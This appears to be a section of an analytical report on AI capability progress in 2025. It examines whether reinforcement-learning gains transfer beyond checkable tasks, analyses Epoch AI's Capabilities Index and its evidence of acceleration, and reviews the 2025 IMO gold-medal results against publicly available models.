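If reinforcement learning produced most of the gains of 2025 and helped only with tasks whose results can be checked, METR's trend and the critics' complaints could both be accurate. Models would have kept getting better at programming while improving little at writing or giving advice. Newport's view that post-training brings narrower gains than pre-training is a version of this argument.

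Toner considers two ways progress could still be broad. Developers could find ways to grade more kinds of work automatically, for example by having one language model judge another's answers, although the judge may reward the wrong things. Skills learned on checkable problems, such as noticing and correcting mistakes, could also carry over to other work.

### Do the gains carry over?

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 openly available models on 16 benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other domains. One programming model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it. If the averages weight all models equally, this model accounts for more than half of the average gain and about two fifths of the average loss.

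The researchers then trained three copies of a small model, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-based questions, with 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with fields such as law, finance and medicine.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained a model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) using reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, and its scores rose on every other benchmark they tried. The table shows some of these results.

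| Benchmark | Content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 13.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 42.6% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% |

Training the same model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, instead of using reinforcement learning, lowered its scores on conversation and instruction-following. This suggests reinforcement learning is less likely than imitation to damage a model's other abilities.

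The two studies may disagree partly because they started from different kinds of models. Huan and colleagues used a model that had only been pre-trained, so some of its gains may have come from learning to give a usable answer at all. Hu and colleagues mostly chose models that could already follow basic instructions, so their study is a stricter test of whether reasoning skills carry over. But all of these models were far smaller than GPT-5, and companies train frontier models on a much wider mix of tasks, so neither study can establish how broadly the leading models improved in 2025.

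AISI's tests in chemistry and biology provide more direct evidence about frontier models. Experts with PhDs scored 38 percent on open-ended biology questions. The best models scored about 40 percent below the experts in 2022 and about 60 percent above them in 2025. In mid-2025, AISI also saw models beat experts for the first time at diagnosing problems with laboratory experiments from images. Progress was therefore not confined to software and mathematics. However, AISI used language models to grade some of this work, and developers can use the same kind of grader in training, so these gains don't show that skills carried over from mathematics and code.

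Writing is probably the clearest example of a task that has no reliable automatic check. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress in mathematics and code, but says that models trained without a reliable check tend to write fluent but low-quality text. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a way to use reinforcement learning on long answers that are hard to check, such as mathematical proofs.

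### Which domains get benchmarks

Nearly all benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can score, so comparing them can't settle the argument. METR warned that reinforcement learning can easily improve models' performance on such tasks. Computer use benchmarks contain these tasks as well as programming ones, so similar growth in both doesn't show that models were improving equally fast at work that only a person can judge.

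METR also considered it plausible that researchers build benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon, which would make AI progress look faster and broader than it is. The same objection applies to METR's own tasks, since one of its researchers wrote in 2026 that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. The benchmarks in the July study hardly cover the main skills of managers and nurses, who METR says have the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

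Models perform substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. This shows that their ability is lower, but not that it is growing more slowly. In the comments on Ho's essay, one reader predicted that models would improve more slowly on benchmarks that track economic value more closely. Kwa expected such tasks to be harder by a constant factor, with scores improving at a similar rate. Deciding between these predictions requires comparing successive models on work that people grade, including office and professional tasks.

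## What did indices that combine many benchmarks show?

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by combining results from about 40 benchmarks into one score for each model. This makes it possible to compare models that weren't tested on the same benchmarks. Unlike METR's time horizons, the ECI doesn't require even a rough estimate of how long tasks take people.

### Why benchmarks have to be joined

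Most benchmarks can distinguish between leading models for only a year or two. The scores in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* for three mathematics tests show this problem. GSM8K consists of simple word problems, and FrontierMath is much harder than the mock AIME. A dash means Epoch AI lists no score.

| Model | Release | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
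| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | – | 6% | 0% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

GPT-4 already scored near the maximum on GSM8K, while FrontierMath was still too hard for GPT-4o. Only the mock AIME has scores for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4 scored 1 percent on it, so the test can't separate GPT-4 from weaker models such as Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which also scored 1 percent.

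Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined tests like these with a method similar to item response theory. They assumed that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores change on either side of that point. METR's curve has the same shape, but Ho and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' scores instead of from how long tasks take humans.

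The formula is simpler as odds:

ln(odds of a correct answer) = a(C − D)

On a given benchmark, each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, which depends on the benchmark's slope. Accounting for the slope makes gains on different benchmarks comparable, which the odds alone are not. A sevenfold rise in the odds on HumanEval and a twofold rise on MMLU may represent the same improvement if the two tests have different slopes.

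Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that together came closest to reproducing all the scores. The method doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume that newer or bigger models are better.

### A worked example and the meaning of a point

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests whether models can write machine learning code for unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, which tests abstract reasoning with puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

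| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Suppose one model has been tested only on WeirdML and scored 39 percent, and another has been tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72 percent. The first would have an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of about 140 and the second about 150. Epoch AI can compare them without a shared benchmark because it has estimated how the two benchmarks relate from other models tested on both. In practice, it includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent, since scores near either end carry little information.

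The example also shows why a gain on one benchmark is a poor measure of progress. A ten-point rise in ECI corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Progress would look much faster to someone who followed only ARC-AGI than to someone who followed only WeirdML, and would then appear to stop as ARC-AGI scores approached 100 percent.

Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126, nearly 24 points below GPT-5.

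According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Eight points a year would then mean a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months. These rates are close to METR's two trends. The agreement is only partly independent evidence, because the conversion comes from comparing the same models on both measures.

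### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the index using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen set a new record when they came out. A line with one bend fitted those records better than a straight line. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that, about 85 percent faster.

The size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier pace and 13 to 18 for the later one, and the acceleration could be from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The change could have come as early as March 2023 or as late as August 2024. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the records, the line with a bend scored better than the straight line in about 80% or 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

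All of those dates are before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, although Epoch AI links the acceleration to them. The method may explain the mismatch. Epoch AI required the two parts of the line to meet, so the line cannot jump. If capability jumped in September, the best-fitting line would probably steepen some months earlier to reach the higher scores.

Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, so the break would be fairly weak evidence on its own. Epoch AI found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons, dated to October 2024, which provides some support.

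The index also shows a flat period, but it began with GPT-4 and ended at about the time Newport claimed progress flattened, in late 2023 or early 2024. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the record score rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 22.4 points in the 16 months up to GPT-5. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, but even if it were 121, the record would have risen more than twice as fast in the later period.

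### The pace within 2025

Progress sped up in 2024, but it could still have slowed in 2025. The table below shows the gains between four of OpenAI's models, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The range in the last column runs from the smallest to the largest gain possible if both models' scores fall within their 90% intervals, so it is wider than a proper 90% interval for the gain.

| Step | Days | Gain in points | Points a year | Range |
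|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (142.7) to o3 (147.1) | 120 | 4.4 | 13.4 | 4.9 to 23 |
| o3 to GPT-5 (150.0) | 113 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 4.8 to 15 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 126 | 5.1 | 14.7 | 8.8 to 21 |
| o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro | 359 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 9.5 to 17 |

The step to GPT-5 was the slowest of the three. At 9.5 points a year, it was closer to the pace before April 2024 than to the pace after it. But the range for that estimate includes the earlier pace and overlaps the 13 to 18 points a year that Epoch AI considers plausible for the later one. Based on these scores, a complete stop that summer is unlikely, but progress could have either continued at its recent rate or fallen back to the earlier one.

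The slow step also depends on starting from o3. In June, OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that reasons for longer, and it scored 147.5. From o3-pro to GPT-5, the rate was 15.7 points a year. This rate covers only 58 days, so it is even less precise, but it shows that choosing a different starting model can remove an apparent slowdown.

GPT-5's score was almost exactly on the longer trend. Epoch AI fitted a line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year and reaches 150.1 on the day of GPT-5's release. o3 was about 1.3 points above the line, which is the main reason the gain from o3 to GPT-5 looks small.

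GPT-5's fit with the trend supports continued progress less strongly than it may seem, because a model no better than o3-pro would also have fit. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model released on the same day as GPT-5 runs from 147.4 to 153.5.

For three months after GPT-5, the index also gave critics better evidence of a stall than they had in August. GPT-5 Pro raised the record by only 0.3 points in October, while the trend line kept rising. By 13 November the record was 3.6 points below the line, about three months behind. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 153.1 on 18 November, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached the line again on 11 December.

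Over the whole year, the pace was 12.6 points, slightly below Epoch AI's figure of 14 for reasoning models. Most of the difference comes from the starting point, because o1 was about 1.6 points above the trend line and GPT-5.2 Pro was almost on it. The lowest rate in the range, 9.5 points a year, is higher than Epoch AI's estimate for the period before April 2024 but within that estimate's interval. The index therefore shows neither a second acceleration in 2025 nor a clear slowdown, and a full return to the pace before April 2024 is unlikely.

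Revisions to the index hardly affect this result. In an edition with data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the year's highest score, at 154.0, and o1 scored 142.3, which gives a rate of 12.7 points a year.

### Eight curves and four measures

A curve with a bend may fit past data well only because it fits the noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested whether curves that allow for acceleration better predicted results held back from the fitting.

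The study used four measures of capability. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1. Epoch AI built the third from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the mock AIME. The fourth came from results on WeirdML V2. For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves.

| Curve | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|
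| One straight line | Constant |
| Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models | Constant within each group, with a possible jump and change of pace between them |
| A straight line, or two segments if the data justify a break | Constant, or changes once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
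| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Rises without limit as a particular date approaches |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of the data, used it to predict later scores, and measured the errors. It then added the next observation and repeated this until the data ran out. For the ECI, the first predictions used only data up to June 2024. Epoch AI calculated errors for several forecast periods but chose in advance to rely mainly on predictions up to six months ahead, which made it harder to pick whichever period gave the most interesting result.

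More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. To check for this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version used only the models that set a record, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values. One held each record until the next, and the other drew a straight line between records. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

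Three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index) showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump in scores, and their scores then rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact form of the growth.

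Epoch AI left out single observations or short stretches of data and checked whether the ranking of the curves changed, to see which were nearly as good as the best one. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

The study was better suited to finding an acceleration than a slowdown, because Epoch AI restricted five of the eight curves to steady or accelerating growth. The separate lines and the line with a break could have shown a slowdown. The most useful result for 2025 is that a straight line for reasoning models predicted well, since a marked slowdown during the year would have made its predictions too high.

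The three measures also overlap. The ECI includes some of the same mathematics tests as the mathematics index, and all three mostly track the same models, so their agreement is less convincing than agreement between three unrelated measures would be.

### The measure that did not accelerate

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line made the best predictions. Models kept improving through 2025, but there was no sign that they improved faster after reasoning models arrived.

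Epoch AI suggests that the test's unusual conditions may explain this. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. Companies had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such limits, so that training may have helped less on this test than on others.

If this explanation is right, the acceleration was narrower than the argument about automatically checkable tasks implies. A computer can score WeirdML as easily as any other programming test. Models would have sped up only on the kinds of checkable work that companies trained them for.

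Epoch AI may also have missed a real change, because it had only about one year of WeirdML V2 scores from before reasoning models with which to estimate the earlier pace. This one benchmark can't show that progress elsewhere failed to accelerate, but it is a reason not to assume that the faster pace applied to everything.

### A composite that changes its tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a simpler composite called the Intelligence Index. It combines a fixed set of evaluations that the company runs itself. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) reported that GPT-5 set a new high on its eight evaluations. The ECI showed the same leader in August 2025.

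The result applied to GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis found substantial differences between the four effort settings, and the highest used 23 times as many tokens as the lowest.

The Intelligence Index is less useful for measuring the pace of progress over several years because Artificial Analysis replaces evaluations as models saturate them. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, version 4.0 averaged ten benchmarks, three of them new, and GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 51. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 on version 4.3, from September 2026.

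Comparing average scores from different versions of an index can make OpenAI's newer models look worse than its older ones, because the average falls when a hard test replaces an easy one. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is and adjusts for it in the ECI, where GPT-5.2 scores 153.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1. Averages are a fair way to rank models released at about the same time if they come from the same version of the index, since every model then faces the same tests.

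### Does the result depend on the scale?

The ECI's scale is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect whether the index shows progress speeding up. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores. If it had set them at 1,300 and 1,500, every yearly gain would be ten times larger and the ratios between the gains would be the same.

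A more serious version of the objection is that points may represent different amounts of ability in different parts of the scale. If each point above 130 represented half as much improvement as each point below 130, most of the acceleration would disappear. Epoch AI says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this follows from the assumed S-shaped curve, and no experiment has confirmed it.

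Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line relationship with capability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take humans. Equal gains on the ECI therefore correspond to roughly equal percentage increases in time horizon. This makes it somewhat less likely that the break comes from a peculiarity of the ECI, but it is uncertain whether each doubling of task length represents an equal gain in capability.

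A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argued that, because the index left out models from before 2023, there was no evidence that the method would keep working once models had saturated today's tests. Epoch AI later included models going back to December 2021 in its analysis of the 2024 break. The extra models hardly changed the rankings, and the conclusions were much the same without them. However, the early scores are very uncertain because few of those models were run on enough of the same tests.

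### Does it depend on the choice of benchmarks?

The ECI reflects only the benchmarks that go into it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks cover only part of economically useful work. Arbitrarily splitting a benchmark in two would also give it more influence, because the method uses each benchmark's overall score instead of the answers to individual questions.

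Developers' own reports can also bias an index, because a company can publish its best results and omit the rest. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running many tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad. It has no similar way to correct for companies training models to do well on particular benchmarks. Doing this to the same extent every year would inflate scores but leave the measured pace roughly right, whereas if companies did more of it after 2024, some of the acceleration would not be a general improvement.

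Reducing a model to one number also hides its strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

At the end of 2025, the year's great leap would have looked like Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's measure, but Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 Pro on the ECI. On METR's original suite, Opus 4.5 had more than twice GPT-5's time horizon. At five ECI points per doubling, it should have scored above 155, but it scored 149.97, practically the same as GPT-5. Chance errors in METR's estimate may account for part of the gap, but the different mix of tasks probably matters too.

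*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaced the single overall score with four separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests. By its estimates, models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. An overall score can rise steadily even when progress is uneven across these areas.

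### A single jump or a faster rate?

Reasoning models could have raised scores once without changing the pace of progress afterwards. A straight line fitted through the years before and after such a jump would be steeper than the underlying pace, and a reader could mistake the one-time gain for lasting acceleration.

Epoch AI's two lines let us separate these effects. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to almost nine months of progress at the older pace of just over 6 points a year. If nothing else had changed, the best models' scores would have kept rising at the older pace from their new level.

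| Date | Expected record after a jump alone | Actual record |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 143 | 150.0 (GPT-5) |
| 9 June 2026 | 148 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |

GPT-5 scored about seven points higher than a jump alone would predict, and the gap had doubled by the following June, so the rate of progress must have risen too. The size of the increase is less certain because the slower line covers only models without extended reasoning and ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By then, companies had begun to put much of their effort into reasoning models, and we don't know how fast progress would have been if they had not.

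A temporary acceleration is harder to rule out. If the speedup came from expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, as *METR Time Horizons* argued, growth could look like a permanent change of pace on the index for several years and then slow. But no such slowdown had appeared by the end of 2025, and the records up to June 2026 still fit the same 14-point line.

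## What did the gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad show?

METR's time horizons and the ECI cover only models that outsiders can test. In July 2025, less than three weeks before GPT-5 came out, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model the public could not use had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). If these unreleased models were far ahead, tests of released models missed part of the year's progress.

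The IMO is an annual contest for pre-university students, who compete in national teams of six. Contestants use only pen and paper to solve three problems in each of two sessions, which last four and a half hours each. Every problem requires a proof and is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Gold in 2025 required at least 35 points, and Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that 67 of the 630 contestants won gold.

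### Two scores of 35

Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6, so each scored 35 points. Google's model was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that IMO coordinators, who mark the students' work, graded its proofs. OpenAI did not enter officially. It gave the problems to an experimental model and had three former IMO medallists grade each proof independently, then agree on a score. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects OpenAI's statements.

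The IMO confirmed that Google's proofs were complete and correct, but its president, Gregor Dolinar, said that it could not validate the methods, the amount of compute or the absence of human help (quoted by the mathematician Emily Riehl in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*). In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of the markers also doubted the grading, because company representatives had walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to mark proofs on the spot, without the consultation that keeps students' marks consistent.

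The scores are still hard to dispute, because both companies published their proofs. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) examined the proofs and reported that each model solved the five problems with no logical gaps. Outsiders know much less about how the models found these proofs. The table summarises what the companies disclosed, including remarks by OpenAI's Jerry Tworek in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

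| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Training | Extra reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data | General-purpose reinforcement learning, with "very little IMO-specific work" (Tworek) |
| Help during the test | A collection of good solutions to other problems, and general hints on IMO problems | No tools or internet |
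| Parallel attempts | Yes, number not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Total compute | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Selection of the final answer | Not disclosed in detail | Not disclosed |

In a later paper from the company, Trinh, Le and Jung (2025) describe IMO-Bench, a set of Olympiad-level tests that they say played a crucial role in Google's gold-medal result. OpenAI's Noam Brown said his company had also collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data.

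The missing details matter because exam conditions can greatly change a test's difficulty. The mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, imagined a team leader who lets six students work on the same problem together, suggests promising approaches, and hands in only the best solution. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could then reliably win gold. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company had not disclosed in advance.

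*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* replies that almost no high school student could solve even one problem with most of these advantages, so the models' ability is impressive either way. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that the models can do difficult mathematics, but it is less helpful for measuring progress, which requires comparing models under similar conditions.

### From formal proofs to ordinary language

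A year earlier, Google DeepMind had scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, by combining two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then took two to three days to solve four of the six problems.

With automatic checking, a system can keep searching until the checker accepts a proof. But somebody has to translate each problem into a formal language, and the method is useless for work that nobody can express in one.

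In 2025, Gemini and OpenAI's model read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language. No program could tell them whether a proof was correct, so they had to judge their own arguments well enough to submit a sound one. OpenAI's model apparently judged its work correctly even on problem 6, which it failed to solve. Alexander Wei, who led the project, said the model "knew" it didn't have a correct solution.

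The IMO result is relevant to the argument that reinforcement learning improves only work that a computer can check. Brown said that OpenAI had developed techniques for tasks that are hard to verify, and contrasted the IMO's long proofs with the AIME's answers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If he is right, the gains of 2025 were not limited to tasks with automatic grading. But OpenAI did not explain the techniques. Mathematicians also have unusually clear standards for a valid proof, so success here doesn't show that the same training would work for essays or business advice, where experts often disagree about quality.

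Systems that write formal proofs could also reach the same score. Riehl reports that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems, and that ByteDance solved four, enough for a silver medal. These systems still needed the problems translated into a formal language and days of computation. Working in ordinary language therefore made AI systems more general and faster, even where it did not increase the number of problems solved.

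Speed is also hard to compare without knowing how much computation was used. A company can run thousands of processors at once and do a huge amount of computation in four and a half hours. Tao compared this to putting students in a machine that gives them months to think while only hours pass outside.

### Publicly available models on the same problems

MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, gave the 2025 problems to models that anyone could use. A model released before the contest cannot have seen the problems in training. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs, compared them in a knockout tournament, and submitted the winner (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). The researchers repeated this four times for every problem, and two human judges graded each submission.

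The table shows the average marks and the difficulty ratings that Epoch AI cites from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. On his MOHS scale, 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Google's and OpenAI's experimental models | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 7 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
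| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 7 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 7 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 7 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | 35 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 |

None of the public models reached the 19 points needed for bronze. Grok 4 scored only 5, partly because it often gave an answer with hardly any explanation. GPT-5 averaged 91 percent on four contests that require only a final answer, but scored 38 percent on the IMO. The four contests took place before GPT-5's release, so some of the problems might have been in its training data, but this probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

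GPT-5 scored 9 points more than o3, at practically the same cost of about $55 per run through the six problems, and did at least as well on every problem. Treating the six problems as a random sample gives a rough 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 17 points for the gain. This is evidence that GPT-5 was better than o3 at writing proofs, but not a good estimate of how much better. GPT-5 came out about three weeks after the contest, so OpenAI could in principle have trained it on the problems, although it had little time to do so.

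The method of selecting proofs made a big difference. One judge who looked at some of the raw proofs estimated that the models would have scored below 10 percent without the tournament. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reports that a more elaborate procedure got correct solutions to five problems from a model that averaged 13 points in MathArena's test. But a commenter on the coordinator's post noted that Huang and Yang had suggested using induction on the first problem and analytic geometry on the second, and Epoch AI pointed out that nobody had independently verified the result.

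The same effect appeared a year later. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) found that changing the software around GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, raised its score on the 2026 IMO problems from 20.7 to 32 points.

### The gap between internal and released models

The GPT-5 available to the public in August 2025 scored 16 points on the IMO problems, while an unreleased experimental OpenAI model had scored 35. Wei had said in July that GPT-5 would come out soon, but that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with the IMO model's mathematical ability for several months. According to The Decoder, the two models were unrelated, and a small team had developed the experimental one.

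Google's gap was probably smaller. Thang Luong, who led its IMO project, told Axios that the model was "very close to the main Gemini model" and that trusted testers would get it very soon. But in September, Google was still offering its subscribers a lightweight version of Deep Think.

The 19-point gap between GPT-5 and OpenAI's experimental model is not entirely a difference in ability. Brown said that the experimental model thought for hours, and OpenAI may have spent far more on each problem than MathArena's researchers could afford. A fair comparison would give both models the same amount of compute. Google DeepMind (2026) published such a comparison for two versions of Deep Think, using the proof-writing part of IMO-Bench. More compute raised the scores to as much as 90 percent, but the January 2026 version also consistently outperformed an earlier one. At Google, at least, both the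 model and the compute contributed to progress.

People who judged AI progress by GPT-5 were therefore judging a product that was weaker at mathematics than a model OpenAI had not released. That model was an experiment and might have been too slow or expensive for millions of users, but its existence qualifies Obsolete's argument that competition had left no large backlog of unreleased models before GPT-5.

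A gap between internal and released models makes progress look slower than it is only if the gap is growing. If companies always released their models six months after building them, the public would see the same improvements six months late, but at the same rate. The IMO results show that there was a gap in July 2025, but not whether it was larger than a year earlier.

### What one contest can show about the pace

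The best AI score rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, a gain equal to one additional problem. The change from silver to gold sounds more dramatic because 35 was exactly the gold threshold, and with one point less, both models would have won silver. The threshold also varies by year, and in 2026 it was 29, so a score of 30 won gold but would not have in 2025.

The 2025 problems were particularly unhelpful for measuring ability. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but this one had five with difficulty ratings of 25 or below and one rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. Any model that could reliably solve problems rated 25, but not those rated 50, would have scored 35 points, so models with very different abilities could have got the same score.

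Epoch AI argued that earlier models had already shown the abilities needed to solve the five problems. In May, Google had reported that Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty from the USAMO, a similarly hard US contest. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The rating of the hardest problem AI solved at the IMO fell from 40 in 2024 to 25 in 2025, even though the score rose. The rating probably fell because the 2025 contest had no problem between those levels.

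The difficulty ratings describe what is hard for people, which is not always what is hard for models. Problem 1 concerns lines that cover a triangular arrangement of points. People can solve it fairly easily by noticing that one of the lines must cover a side of the triangle, which reduces every larger case to a small one. The experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove this, and o3 scored zero on the problem. Problem 3 had the highest rating of the five, but it can be solved by the obvious approach of trying prime numbers, which models were already good at.

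Epoch AI considered reliability the main achievement. Each model got one submission per problem and made no serious mistake in five long proofs. This was a large change since the USAMO in March for models that write proofs in ordinary language. No model did well on the USAMO at first, and by the summer the best general-purpose models could solve two of its six problems, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. At the IMO, two models solved five of six. The contests differ, and Epoch AI thought models already had most of the necessary skills in March, so the result does not give a reliable rate of progress. But it is hard to reconcile with a complete stop in mathematical progress in the first half of 2025.

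In OpenAI's announcement, Wei estimated that top human solvers need about 0.1 minutes for a GSM8K problem, 1 minute for a MATH problem, 10 minutes for an AIME problem and 100 minutes for an IMO problem. These tenfold increases suggest a longer trend, similar to METR's growing time horizons. But Wei gave neither the dates at which models mastered each test nor a common success rate, so a doubling time can't be calculated from these figures alone. METR's July study had already put the horizon for contest mathematics at roughly 50 to 200 minutes, so a model that solved several 100-minute problems was not obviously ahead of that trend.

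Contest results are also a poor guide to mathematical research. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, noted that the skills the IMO tests are sometimes useful in research but far from the most important. Results from early 2026 partly support this view. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro solved several open or supposedly open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but experts generally regard them as low-hanging fruit. One turned out to be a problem from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the IMO.

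### Later contests

In September 2025, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. It solved one problem that no university team solved, according to Google's own announcement, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025). Unlike proofs, contest programs are easy to check automatically, so this result adds little evidence about whether progress extended to harder-to-grade work.

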